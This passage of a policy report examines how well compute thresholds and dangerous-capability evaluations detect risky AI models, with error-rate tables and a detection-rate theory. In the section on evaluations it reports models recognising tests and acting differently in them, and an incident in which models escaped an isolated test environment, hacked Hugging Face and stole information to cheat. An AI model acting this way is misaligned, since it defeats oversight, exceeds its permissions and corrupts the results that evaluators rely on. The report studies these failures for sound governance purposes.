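| Below 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 9 | 24 | 33 |

The cutoff flags 4 of the 9 capable models, a sensitivity of 44%, and leaves 21 of the 24 other models unflagged, a specificity of 88%. A regulator who evaluated only flagged models could therefore find at most 44% of the capable ones, compared with 80% of the dangerous ones in the running example. Of the 26 models below the cutoff, 5 (19%) are capable.

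Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a different first stage that exempts models scoring under 65% on MMLU-Pro from further tests. All nine capable models score at least 65%, as do five of the others, so this screen would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79%. Comparing these figures with those for the compute cutoff favors the benchmark screen, because MMLU-Pro makes up about a quarter of the score that defines capability. A benchmark screen also cannot flag a model before it is trained.

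### How firm the count is

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their table a proof of concept with many known failures. The worst one they identify is DeepSeek-R1's rank of 31st out of 33, which resulted from the model repeatedly running out of tokens before submitting an answer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.7 and GPT-4o about 129. R1 used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so correcting its score adds a capable model below the cutoff and lowers sensitivity to 4 out of 10.

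QwQ-32B-Preview may have had the same problem. It solved 81% of the programming tasks but scored under 3% on each of the other benchmarks, which is hard to explain by lack of ability. If it also counts as capable, sensitivity is 4 out of 11, or 36%. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has an implausibly high score in the table: 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, the same as o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing scores statistically, which might explain it. The model's overall score is so low that the error does not affect the count.

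Uncertainty about compute matters more. The next table starts from the count with DeepSeek-R1 corrected and then changes the doubtful entries.

| Assumption | Capable models above the cutoff | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 corrected, nothing else changed | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro are really below | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash is really above | 5 of 10 | 50% |
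| o1-mini and o3-mini are really above | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, both mini models and Qwen2.5-72B are really above | 8 of 10 | 80% |

Only the last row reaches the 80% sensitivity used in the running example, and it requires every doubtful case to be resolved in the cutoff's favor. Even if all the original entries were correct, catching 4 of 9 capable models would be compatible with a long-run sensitivity from 19% to 73%. That range also assumes a random sample of models, but researchers chose these 33.

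The choice of reference model has a small effect on sensitivity. Mistral Large 2 scores 0.94, and two more percentage points on MMLU-Pro would take it past GPT-4o. Counting it as capable would raise the original sensitivity from 44% to 50%. Using Claude 3 Opus as the reference would also give 50%, with 7 of 14 capable models above the cutoff. To test the stability of their ranking, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the benchmark results, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.91), but noise of this size could easily move a model close to the reference to the other side of it.

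By July 2025, GPT-4o was no longer a realistic reference, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Epoch AI's index, with data to June 2026, allows a partial check against o1, which scores 142.7. At least seven models with estimated compute below 10^25 FLOP score at least as high, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. Three others that score this high have estimates above the cutoff: GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

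The records show that the cutoff misses some models at o1's level, but not what share of them it misses. They don't establish that it now catches only 30%, because most of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no compute estimate. Many of those models are probably above 10^25. All seven models below the cutoff come from Chinese developers who publish their models' weights, which makes their compute much easier to estimate.

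These counts don't measure danger. A model can beat GPT-4o at mathematics and still be unable to help anyone make a weapon, and a specialised biological tool might be dangerous even if it fails all four benchmarks. The cutoff's sensitivity to dangerous models could therefore be higher or lower than 44%.

### Errors in the compute figures

Epoch AI searched major developers' releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and found 33 models that it puts above 10^25 FLOP. It could not rule out another 22. For some of these, the range of possible values included the cutoff. For the rest, Epoch AI had no estimate but suspected that the model might be above the cutoff, based on its ranking and its developer's resources.

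Epoch AI can calculate a model's training compute when the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. For many closed language models, it has to estimate compute from benchmark scores instead. It uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median.

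Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known figures for some models and estimating them. It estimated Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 cutoff, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and its estimate for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low. The errors averaged a factor of 2.2. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3 Opus, has roughly a one in three chance of being below the cutoff. For GPT-4o, estimated at 3.8 × 10^25, the chance is about one in ten.

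These errors also tend to make the cutoff look more effective than it is. If a model achieves high scores with unusually little compute, Epoch AI's method will overestimate its compute and may place it above 10^25. The model would then count as detected even though the cutoff would miss it. Of the four capable models above the cutoff, Epoch AI inferred the compute of three from their scores, and its case for o1 also depends partly on o1's capability.

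Only the compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has much independent support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At Heim and Koessler's rental price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 operations.

Direct estimates can be far off too. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels a figure "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. DeepSeek-V3's figure is "Confident", and even three times its value would be just under the European cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while its 2026 data give 3.8 × 10^26, six times as much. Both estimates are above the European cutoff, but only the later one is above California's 10^26.

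A regulator that had the developers' own figures would avoid most of this error. Its screen may therefore be more precise than outsiders can tell, but better figures would not change the number of capable models that were actually trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

### From correlation to sensitivity

Researchers report the correlation between compute and capability more often than the share of capable models that a cutoff catches. That share, the cutoff's sensitivity, can be calculated from the correlation with some assumptions about how models are distributed.

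Let X be the logarithm of a model's compute and Y its capability, each measured in standard deviations from the median. Suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation r. This means that each follows a bell curve and that we can write

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z follows the same bell curve as X but is unrelated to it. If we plot every model with X on one axis and Z on the other, the cloud of points is round. The share of models in any wedge drawn from the centre therefore depends only on the wedge's angle.

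Models with above-median compute fill half the plane. Models with above-median capability fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle whose cosine is r. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 180° minus the tilt. Dividing this wedge by 180° gives the share of capable models that are above the compute cutoff:

sensitivity = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At a correlation of 0.5, for example, the tilt is 60° and the overlap is 120°, so the cutoff catches 67% of capable models. At zero correlation it catches half of them, which is no better than chance.

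Real cutoffs are much higher than the median, so the same correlation gives a different result. The last column below uses the proportions of the running example, in which the screen flags 13.5% of models and 5% are dangerous, and treats the dangerous models as the most capable ones.

| Correlation | Both cut at the median | Both cut at the top 10% | Running example's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
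| 0.5 | 67% | 32% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 56% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 69% | 93% |

When both cutoffs are at the top 10%, even a correlation of 0.9 leaves almost a third of the most capable models unflagged. The screen in the running example catches a larger share because it flags nearly three times as many models as there are dangerous ones, but it still needs a correlation of about 0.8 to reach a sensitivity of 80%.

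The available data suggest a weaker link between compute and capability. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, a correlation of about 0.57. At that correlation, and with the running example's proportions, the screen would catch 53% of the most capable models. Among major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation, a correlation of 0.67, and the screen would catch 64%.

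The count of 33 models is consistent with this. Of the 33, 7 are above the cutoff and 9 are capable. Under the formula's assumptions, a correlation of about 0.56 then gives a sensitivity of 44%. The close match with Mertens and colleagues' result is partly luck, because the count is so uncertain.

Correlations depend on which models researchers include. Adding hundreds of tiny, weak models would strengthen the correlation without helping the cutoff catch any additional capable models. The assumption of joint normality is also least reliable for the largest and most capable models, where there is little data to check it.

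### Why the ceiling moves

As algorithms improve, more of the new models at a given level of capability fall below an unchanged cutoff, while bigger training budgets increase the number of capable models above it. The detection ceiling rises if the number of capable models above the cutoff grows faster than the number below, and falls if it grows more slowly.

In the running example, 40 of the 50 dangerous models are above the cutoff. Suppose developers release 50 more the next year. If 45 of these are above the cutoff, the ceiling rises from 80% to 85%, but the number of models the cutoff misses also rises, from 10 to 15. If only 20 are above it, the ceiling falls to 60% and the cutoff misses 40.

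Epoch AI's index shows how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability can fall. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 128.8 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131.0 with about 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fortieth as much. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter of Phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Phi-4 would still be far below the cutoff if that compute were counted, as it is under EU law. Models trained on such text may also do better on benchmarks than in real use.

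A model below the cutoff also overtook o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. By July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored higher than o1 with about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than half the cutoff.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs kept growing. Grok 4 scores 147.1 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, scores 146.6 and used about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. The compute figure for Grok 4 is "Speculative", but even if it were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would have used about four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2. A regulator looking for models at o1's level would want to catch both, but the European cutoff catches only Grok 4.

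Some models are so close to the cutoff that outsiders cannot tell which side they are on. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the cutoff, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The model's score of 149.7 is nearly the same as GPT-5's, which used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro might not count as a miss under the EU's standard, which is relative to the most advanced models. The leading models in Epoch AI's June 2026 data score about 161. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was perhaps ten months behind the leaders. As long as the best models continue to use more than 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff can catch nearly all of them while missing a growing share of the models that match last year's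 best.

A regulator would have to update a relative standard often. GPT-4 had the highest index score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for more than 98 days, and the typical lead has been about seven weeks. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the reference model and the benchmarks every six months. Kumar and Manning's forecasts of growing model counts instead assume a fixed cutoff.

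### Hooker's critique

In July 2024, before reasoning models existed, Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute cutoffs were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast, and that nobody could predict well which abilities would emerge at which scale. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. No deployed model had yet reached the American cutoff, and the first above it in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025.

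Much of Hooker's evidence came from a public leaderboard of open models. In about two years, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Small models also beat far larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

These comparisons show that size is a loose guide to capability, but they provide little evidence about the cutoff's sensitivity. Neither Llama-3 8B nor Falcon 180B is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff would not have separated them. Measuring how many capable models a cutoff misses requires comparing small models with the best models above it. Few small models compared well with those models in mid-2024, but DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 did by the end of the year, so Hooker was right about the direction of change.

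She also found possible errors of both kinds in the lower American cutoff of 10^23 operations for biological models. A model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that many operations but did not appear much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower cutoff by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica, a large science model with some biological ability, probably would not have counted as a biological model.

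Hooker's own recommendation was a cutoff that adjusts itself each year, combined with other measures of risk.

### Low-compute models

The tenfold fall in model size that *Small models, big threats* reported in January 2026 is based on models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, the study takes the models whose average score on six benchmarks exceeds a chosen threshold, then finds the size that a quarter of them are at or below. That size fell tenfold for a threshold of 35%, which was well below the scores of the best open models of the time. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%. The study also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to these benchmarks.

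The measure is the number of parameters, and developers have been training small models on more and more data. Meta's Llama 3-8B has about a ninth as many parameters as the previous generation's Llama 2-70B, but its training used nearly as much compute (about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 8.1 × 10^23). The compute needed for a given score may therefore have fallen by much less than a factor of ten.

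The study also estimates that ten Nvidia V100 chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough to run any of the harmful campaigns it considers with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. The campaigns, each based on a historical case, include networks of fake social media accounts, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. The study acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out every campaign, but it cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

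If "dangerous" included the ability to run such campaigns, a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would miss most of the dangerous models. Suppose 400 of the running example's 1,000 models could write convincing phishing messages. The screen flags only 135 models, so its sensitivity could not exceed 34%, even if every flagged model had the ability. This limit is more a reason to state which risks the screen is meant to catch than a fault in the screen, because Heim and Koessler intended the cutoff to catch large-scale risks and left many smaller ones to other rules.

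### Reasoning training

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems step by step before answering. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Scores rose from 48% with GPT-4o to 77% with o1 on GPQA Diamond, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Part of the gain came from o1 using more compute for each answer.

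A gain like this can make a model much more capable without taking it across the cutoff. The example model from the start, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adding 10% for reasoning training brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European limit.

For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reasoning training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Adding a fifth to the example model's compute would bring it to 1.08 × 10^25, above the cutoff. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If that growth continued, more reasoning models would cross the cutoff because of this extra training, provided that the rules count it.

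Epoch AI concludes that a simple total of training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability, because a unit of compute now adds more capability at some stages than at others. It still considers compute useful for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, since the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute.

### Inference scaling

Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it generate more text before it responds, which adds nothing to its training compute. If they could do this without limit, a small model could match a large one. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published benchmark runs and found that, to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens over the whole benchmark, while those trained with about 10^24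 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much compute at the time of use. The token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100, but the data behind them are sparse, and Ruiloba Portilla uses tokens as a rough substitute for compute.

Scores also stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute do better with the same number of tokens. The benefit of additional tokens also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from additional tokens on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test called tau2-bench. The smaller model's disadvantage was generally greater on harder tasks, which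 probably include much of what regulators worry about.

The extra cost deters some uses more than others. A company serving millions of customers would rather train a larger model than pay 25 times as much for every answer, but a person who needs only a few dozen good answers might pay it. The cost is also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give very different rates. At that rate, a 25-fold price difference would disappear in about nine months, mostly because developers release better models and cheaper ways of running them.

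## Tests of evaluations: missed capabilities and false alarms

Evaluators have to decide how much text a model may generate before they judge its answer. If they allow much less than a determined attacker would, they may clear a dangerous model. In the running example, evaluators clear four of the 40 dangerous models they test and flag 19 of the 95 safe ones as dangerous, but those rates are invented. Recent experiments show what causes both kinds of error and how much some of the causes can change a test score, but it is much harder to find out how often evaluators misjudge a model.

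### Missed capabilities

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through methods such as writing good prompts, fine-tuning the model and adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe what AI can do, cites the evaluator Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them.

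Evaluators may have too little time or money to test a model well. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's o1 with far fewer resources than METR's own example protocol calls for. METR expected to have underestimated o1's capabilities, because the model had limited computing time and the evaluators had little time to improve the scaffolding.

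Some developers promise to put as much effort into elicitation as an attacker could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one such promise at 75%. The developer listed suitable techniques but did not explain what resources it assumes attackers have or how much compute it uses for fine-tuning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how much a higher token limit can change a model's score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with much higher token limits than evaluators usually set. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit an answer more than once.

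| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
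| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small partly because the limit was raised only slightly, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on only 12 problems. The institute had also run ten models on 71 hacking exercises with a generous limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the end, so even that test understated what they could do.

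As token use increased on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. An evaluation with a fixed token limit can therefore miss more capabilities as models advance.

A test can also miss an ability if it allows only one submission per question. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models resubmit raised their average score from about 24% to 42%, so counting only first answers would have captured 58% of their eventual successes. On FrontierMath, it would have captured 90%. If evaluators raised the alarm at a score of 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a typical model in this study would trigger it only if allowed to resubmit.

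The realistic number of tries depends on the type of danger. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, as they did in half of the runs, resubmission added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with nine without feedback. A hacker often sees at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory advice may wait a long time to find out. Even in the runs without feedback, a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, although a user might not have known which one to trust.

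An evaluation can also miss a capability by chance. AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps to break into. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, one attempt will fail 70% of the time, five will all fail 17% of the time, and ten will all fail 3% of the time.

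Evaluators who leave a model's safeguards on may mistake refusal for inability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to bypass cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at hacking, but an evaluator who counted only how often each model helped could conclude the opposite. Models can also detect some tests and behave differently in them than in ordinary use, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

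### False alarms

A safe model can test positive if the test is easier than the real task. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A model that breaks into such a network might be caught within minutes at a well-defended company.

The same model can score very differently on easier and harder tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 well-scoped hacking tasks (91%). It solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real systems (38%), and none at the highest level of difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. Evaluators who used only the old version would overestimate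 the danger if "dangerous" means able to exploit newly discovered flaws.

Success on paper may also be poor evidence that a model would help an attacker in practice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two biology studies. In the first, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 34% of the AI group did. In the second, 153 people attempted the laboratory work itself, and access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its stages.

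If "dangerous" means enabling novices to do such laboratory work, a regulator relying on the written test might have wrongly classified these models as dangerous. But the laboratory trial does not prove they were safe, because it could have missed a modest effect. Newer models may be more helpful to novices.

A test's format can also distort its results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misrepresent the risks in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, but it does not test this prediction in those areas.

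Models can also cheat on evaluations. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, hacked into Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the test. A score obtained with stolen answers doesn't measure what a model can do, but the theft demonstrated a dangerous ability.

### How testing effort affects detection

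Bova and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of how the chance of detecting danger depends on testing effort. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that each AI model has a true danger level, y_t, which evaluators cannot see. Evaluators test for many different levels, and their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test is positive.

The theory assumes that tests for levels above the true one are never positive, so the estimate cannot be too high, but it is too low whenever the tests closest to the true level miss the ability.

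Let r(u) be the detection rate at level u, meaning the chance of detection per unit of the scale. Now divide the distance from some lower level y up to the true level into tiny steps of width du. The tests within one step miss the danger with probability 1 − r(u)du. The estimate is no higher than y only if the tests in every step miss it, and multiplying all those probabilities gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

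If evaluators test equally thoroughly at every level, r is a constant, k. The chance of detecting that a model has passed a danger threshold y* is then

1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*))

This is the evaluation's sensitivity for a model at level y_t. With k = 0.5, evaluators have a 22% chance of catching a model that is half a unit above the threshold and a 92% chance if it is five units above. Medical tests show similar spectrum effects. Doubling k squares the chance of a miss, so a 10% chance becomes 1%. The theory assumes that the tests' errors are independent, so real evaluators would probably gain less from extra effort.

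The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. If the detection rate is constant, the bias quickly approaches −1/k, so halving the effort doubles the average underestimate.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the theory with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold of 5. They compare two evaluation programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other, and then suppose both have done little testing above level 6. The table uses detection rates that reproduce their results and adds the average underestimate for a model at level 10.

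| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average underestimate at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 4.6 |

In the last row, a model at the top of the scale looks on average only slightly more dangerous than the threshold. If evaluators do little testing at the threshold level, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

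Such a drop in testing could easily happen. Bova and colleagues argue that competition pushes developers to release models quickly, which leaves less time to build tests for the most dangerous abilities. Early estimates might look reassuringly accurate because the first tests were well funded, but later estimates would fall behind the models' abilities just as the models became more dangerous.

Concentrating all testing above the threshold would instead give evaluators little warning that models were approaching it, though they might eventually notice the crossing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe abilities.

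### "Cannot rule out"

Evaluators sometimes conclude only that they cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025.

In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI likewise could not rule out that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's preliminary tests did not show that Astra could do either, but the results were too strong to exclude the possibility.

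A regulator has to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as a positive result. Suppose the evaluators in the running example had reached three kinds of verdict on the 135 flagged models.

| Verdict | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 28 | 5 |
| Cannot rule out | 8 | 14 |
| Ruled out | 4 | 76 |

Counting the middle row as positive gives the example's usual sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% among flagged models. Counting it as negative lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 95%. The whole procedure would then find 28 of the 50 dangerous models instead of 36, but 85% of its positive results would be correct instead of 65%.

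The cautious choice catches eight more dangerous models but also puts safeguards on 14 more safe ones. It is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than 1.75 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, which is surely true when the danger is catastrophic.

How often this verdict comes up depends on the tests as well as the models. Once a model gets nearly full marks on every available test, evaluators can no longer use those tests to clear it. If they count the verdict as positive and do not develop harder tests, specificity will fall as more models that are capable but safe reach the top scores.

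### The Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, using a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run without human help.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It also gives the detailed results.

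| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A tight time limit could easily have produced a false negative. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a five-hour limit would have resulted in 12 failures. With a 40-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures.

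The conditions favoured the models in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Disabling them is the right choice for a capability evaluation, but the results therefore do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

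The models broke into this network under these conditions, so the result cannot be a false alarm about their ability to do that. That they could do the same to a company with active defenders is a fairly strong inference. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to a clear positive in about four months.

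GPT-6 Astra's results also show that failing one hard test is not enough to clear a model. It solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks but broke into AISI's hardest network in every run it completed.

### Why no error rate covers a whole evaluation programme

None of these figures is a sensitivity in the sense used for the running example, which is the share of dangerous models that a test detects. McFadyen and colleagues compare restricted tests with more generous ones, so their data give a relative sensitivity, measured as a share of correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, models achieved 58% of their eventual successes with their first answers. Even the generous test may have missed some abilities.

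The 12 successes in 12 runs measure how reliably one model can attack one network. They suggest a long-run success rate of at least 78%, since a model with a lower rate would have less than about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. They don't measure how many other dangerous models the test would miss. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would be evidence of the test's specificity only if someone had shown by other means that Sol lacked the ability.

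The two biology studies come closer to measuring a false alarm because they compare a written test with the practical work it is supposed to predict. But they cover only one kind of danger and a few models, and the lack of a significant effect does not prove that those models were safe.

Bova and colleagues considered estimating detection rates from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, but found this difficult because such reports typically give the share of tasks a model completed or of answers that showed a certain behaviour. Turning those shares into error rates would require separate experiments on each test's accuracy. The studies from 2025 and 2026 also report scores and successes, and there still appears to be no published error rate for a whole evaluation programme.

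Knowing the error rate of each test would not be enough to work out the error rate of a programme that combines many tests. Suppose it runs one test for each of four kinds of danger and calls a model dangerous if any result is positive. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the errors are independent, the programme wrongly flags about 19% of safe models. If the errors are related, the figure could be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

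To measure a programme's sensitivity directly, researchers would need the reference standard that AI still lacks and a fairly large group of dangerous models. Even if they confirmed all 40 flagged dangerous models in the running example, and evaluators caught 36 of them, the programme's long-run sensitivity could plausibly be between 76% and 97%.

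## Comparing designs by calculation

A regulator has to choose a compute cutoff, and decide what to do about models below it, without knowing the true error rates of either stage. A calculation with invented rates can show what each design would gain or lose and which assumptions matter most, though not which design is best in reality.

### Four designs

The inputs here are all invented. As before, 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Among the 135 models above the current cutoff, evaluators identify 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. Among the other models, they would identify 50% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones.

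A higher cutoff would flag 30 dangerous and 19 safe models, and a lower one would flag 46 dangerous and 285 safe models. The fourth design keeps the present cutoff and adds a second route to evaluation, which brings in six dangerous and 50 safe models that fall below that cutoff. The detection ceiling in the table is the share of dangerous models that reach the evaluators by any route.

| Design | Detection ceiling | Dangerous models detected | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Evaluations |
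|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present cutoff | 80% | 36 | 19 | 65% | 135 |
| Higher cutoff | 60% | 27 | about 4 | 88% | 49 |
| Lower cutoff | 92% | 39 | about 23 | 63% | 331 |
| Present cutoff plus second route | 92% | 39 | 20 | 66% | 191 |

The number of evaluations needed to find one more dangerous model rises steeply as the cutoff falls. With the higher cutoff, evaluators test fewer than two models for each dangerous one they find. Lowering the cutoff to its present level adds 86 evaluations and finds nine more dangerous models, or about ten evaluations for each. Lowering it again adds 196 evaluations and finds only three more, or about 65 for each. Most of the models added in this last step are safe, and evaluators miss half of the dangerous ones among them.

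The second route finds the same three models with 56 extra evaluations, or about 19 each. It lifts the ceiling because a model no longer has to be above the cutoff to reach the evaluators. The share of dangerous models that reach them becomes

P(F | D) + P(R and not F | D)

where R means that the second route selects the model. Here that is 40/50 + 6/50, or 92%. The earlier proof still applies, with "flagged or selected" in place of "flagged", so the procedure has a new ceiling.

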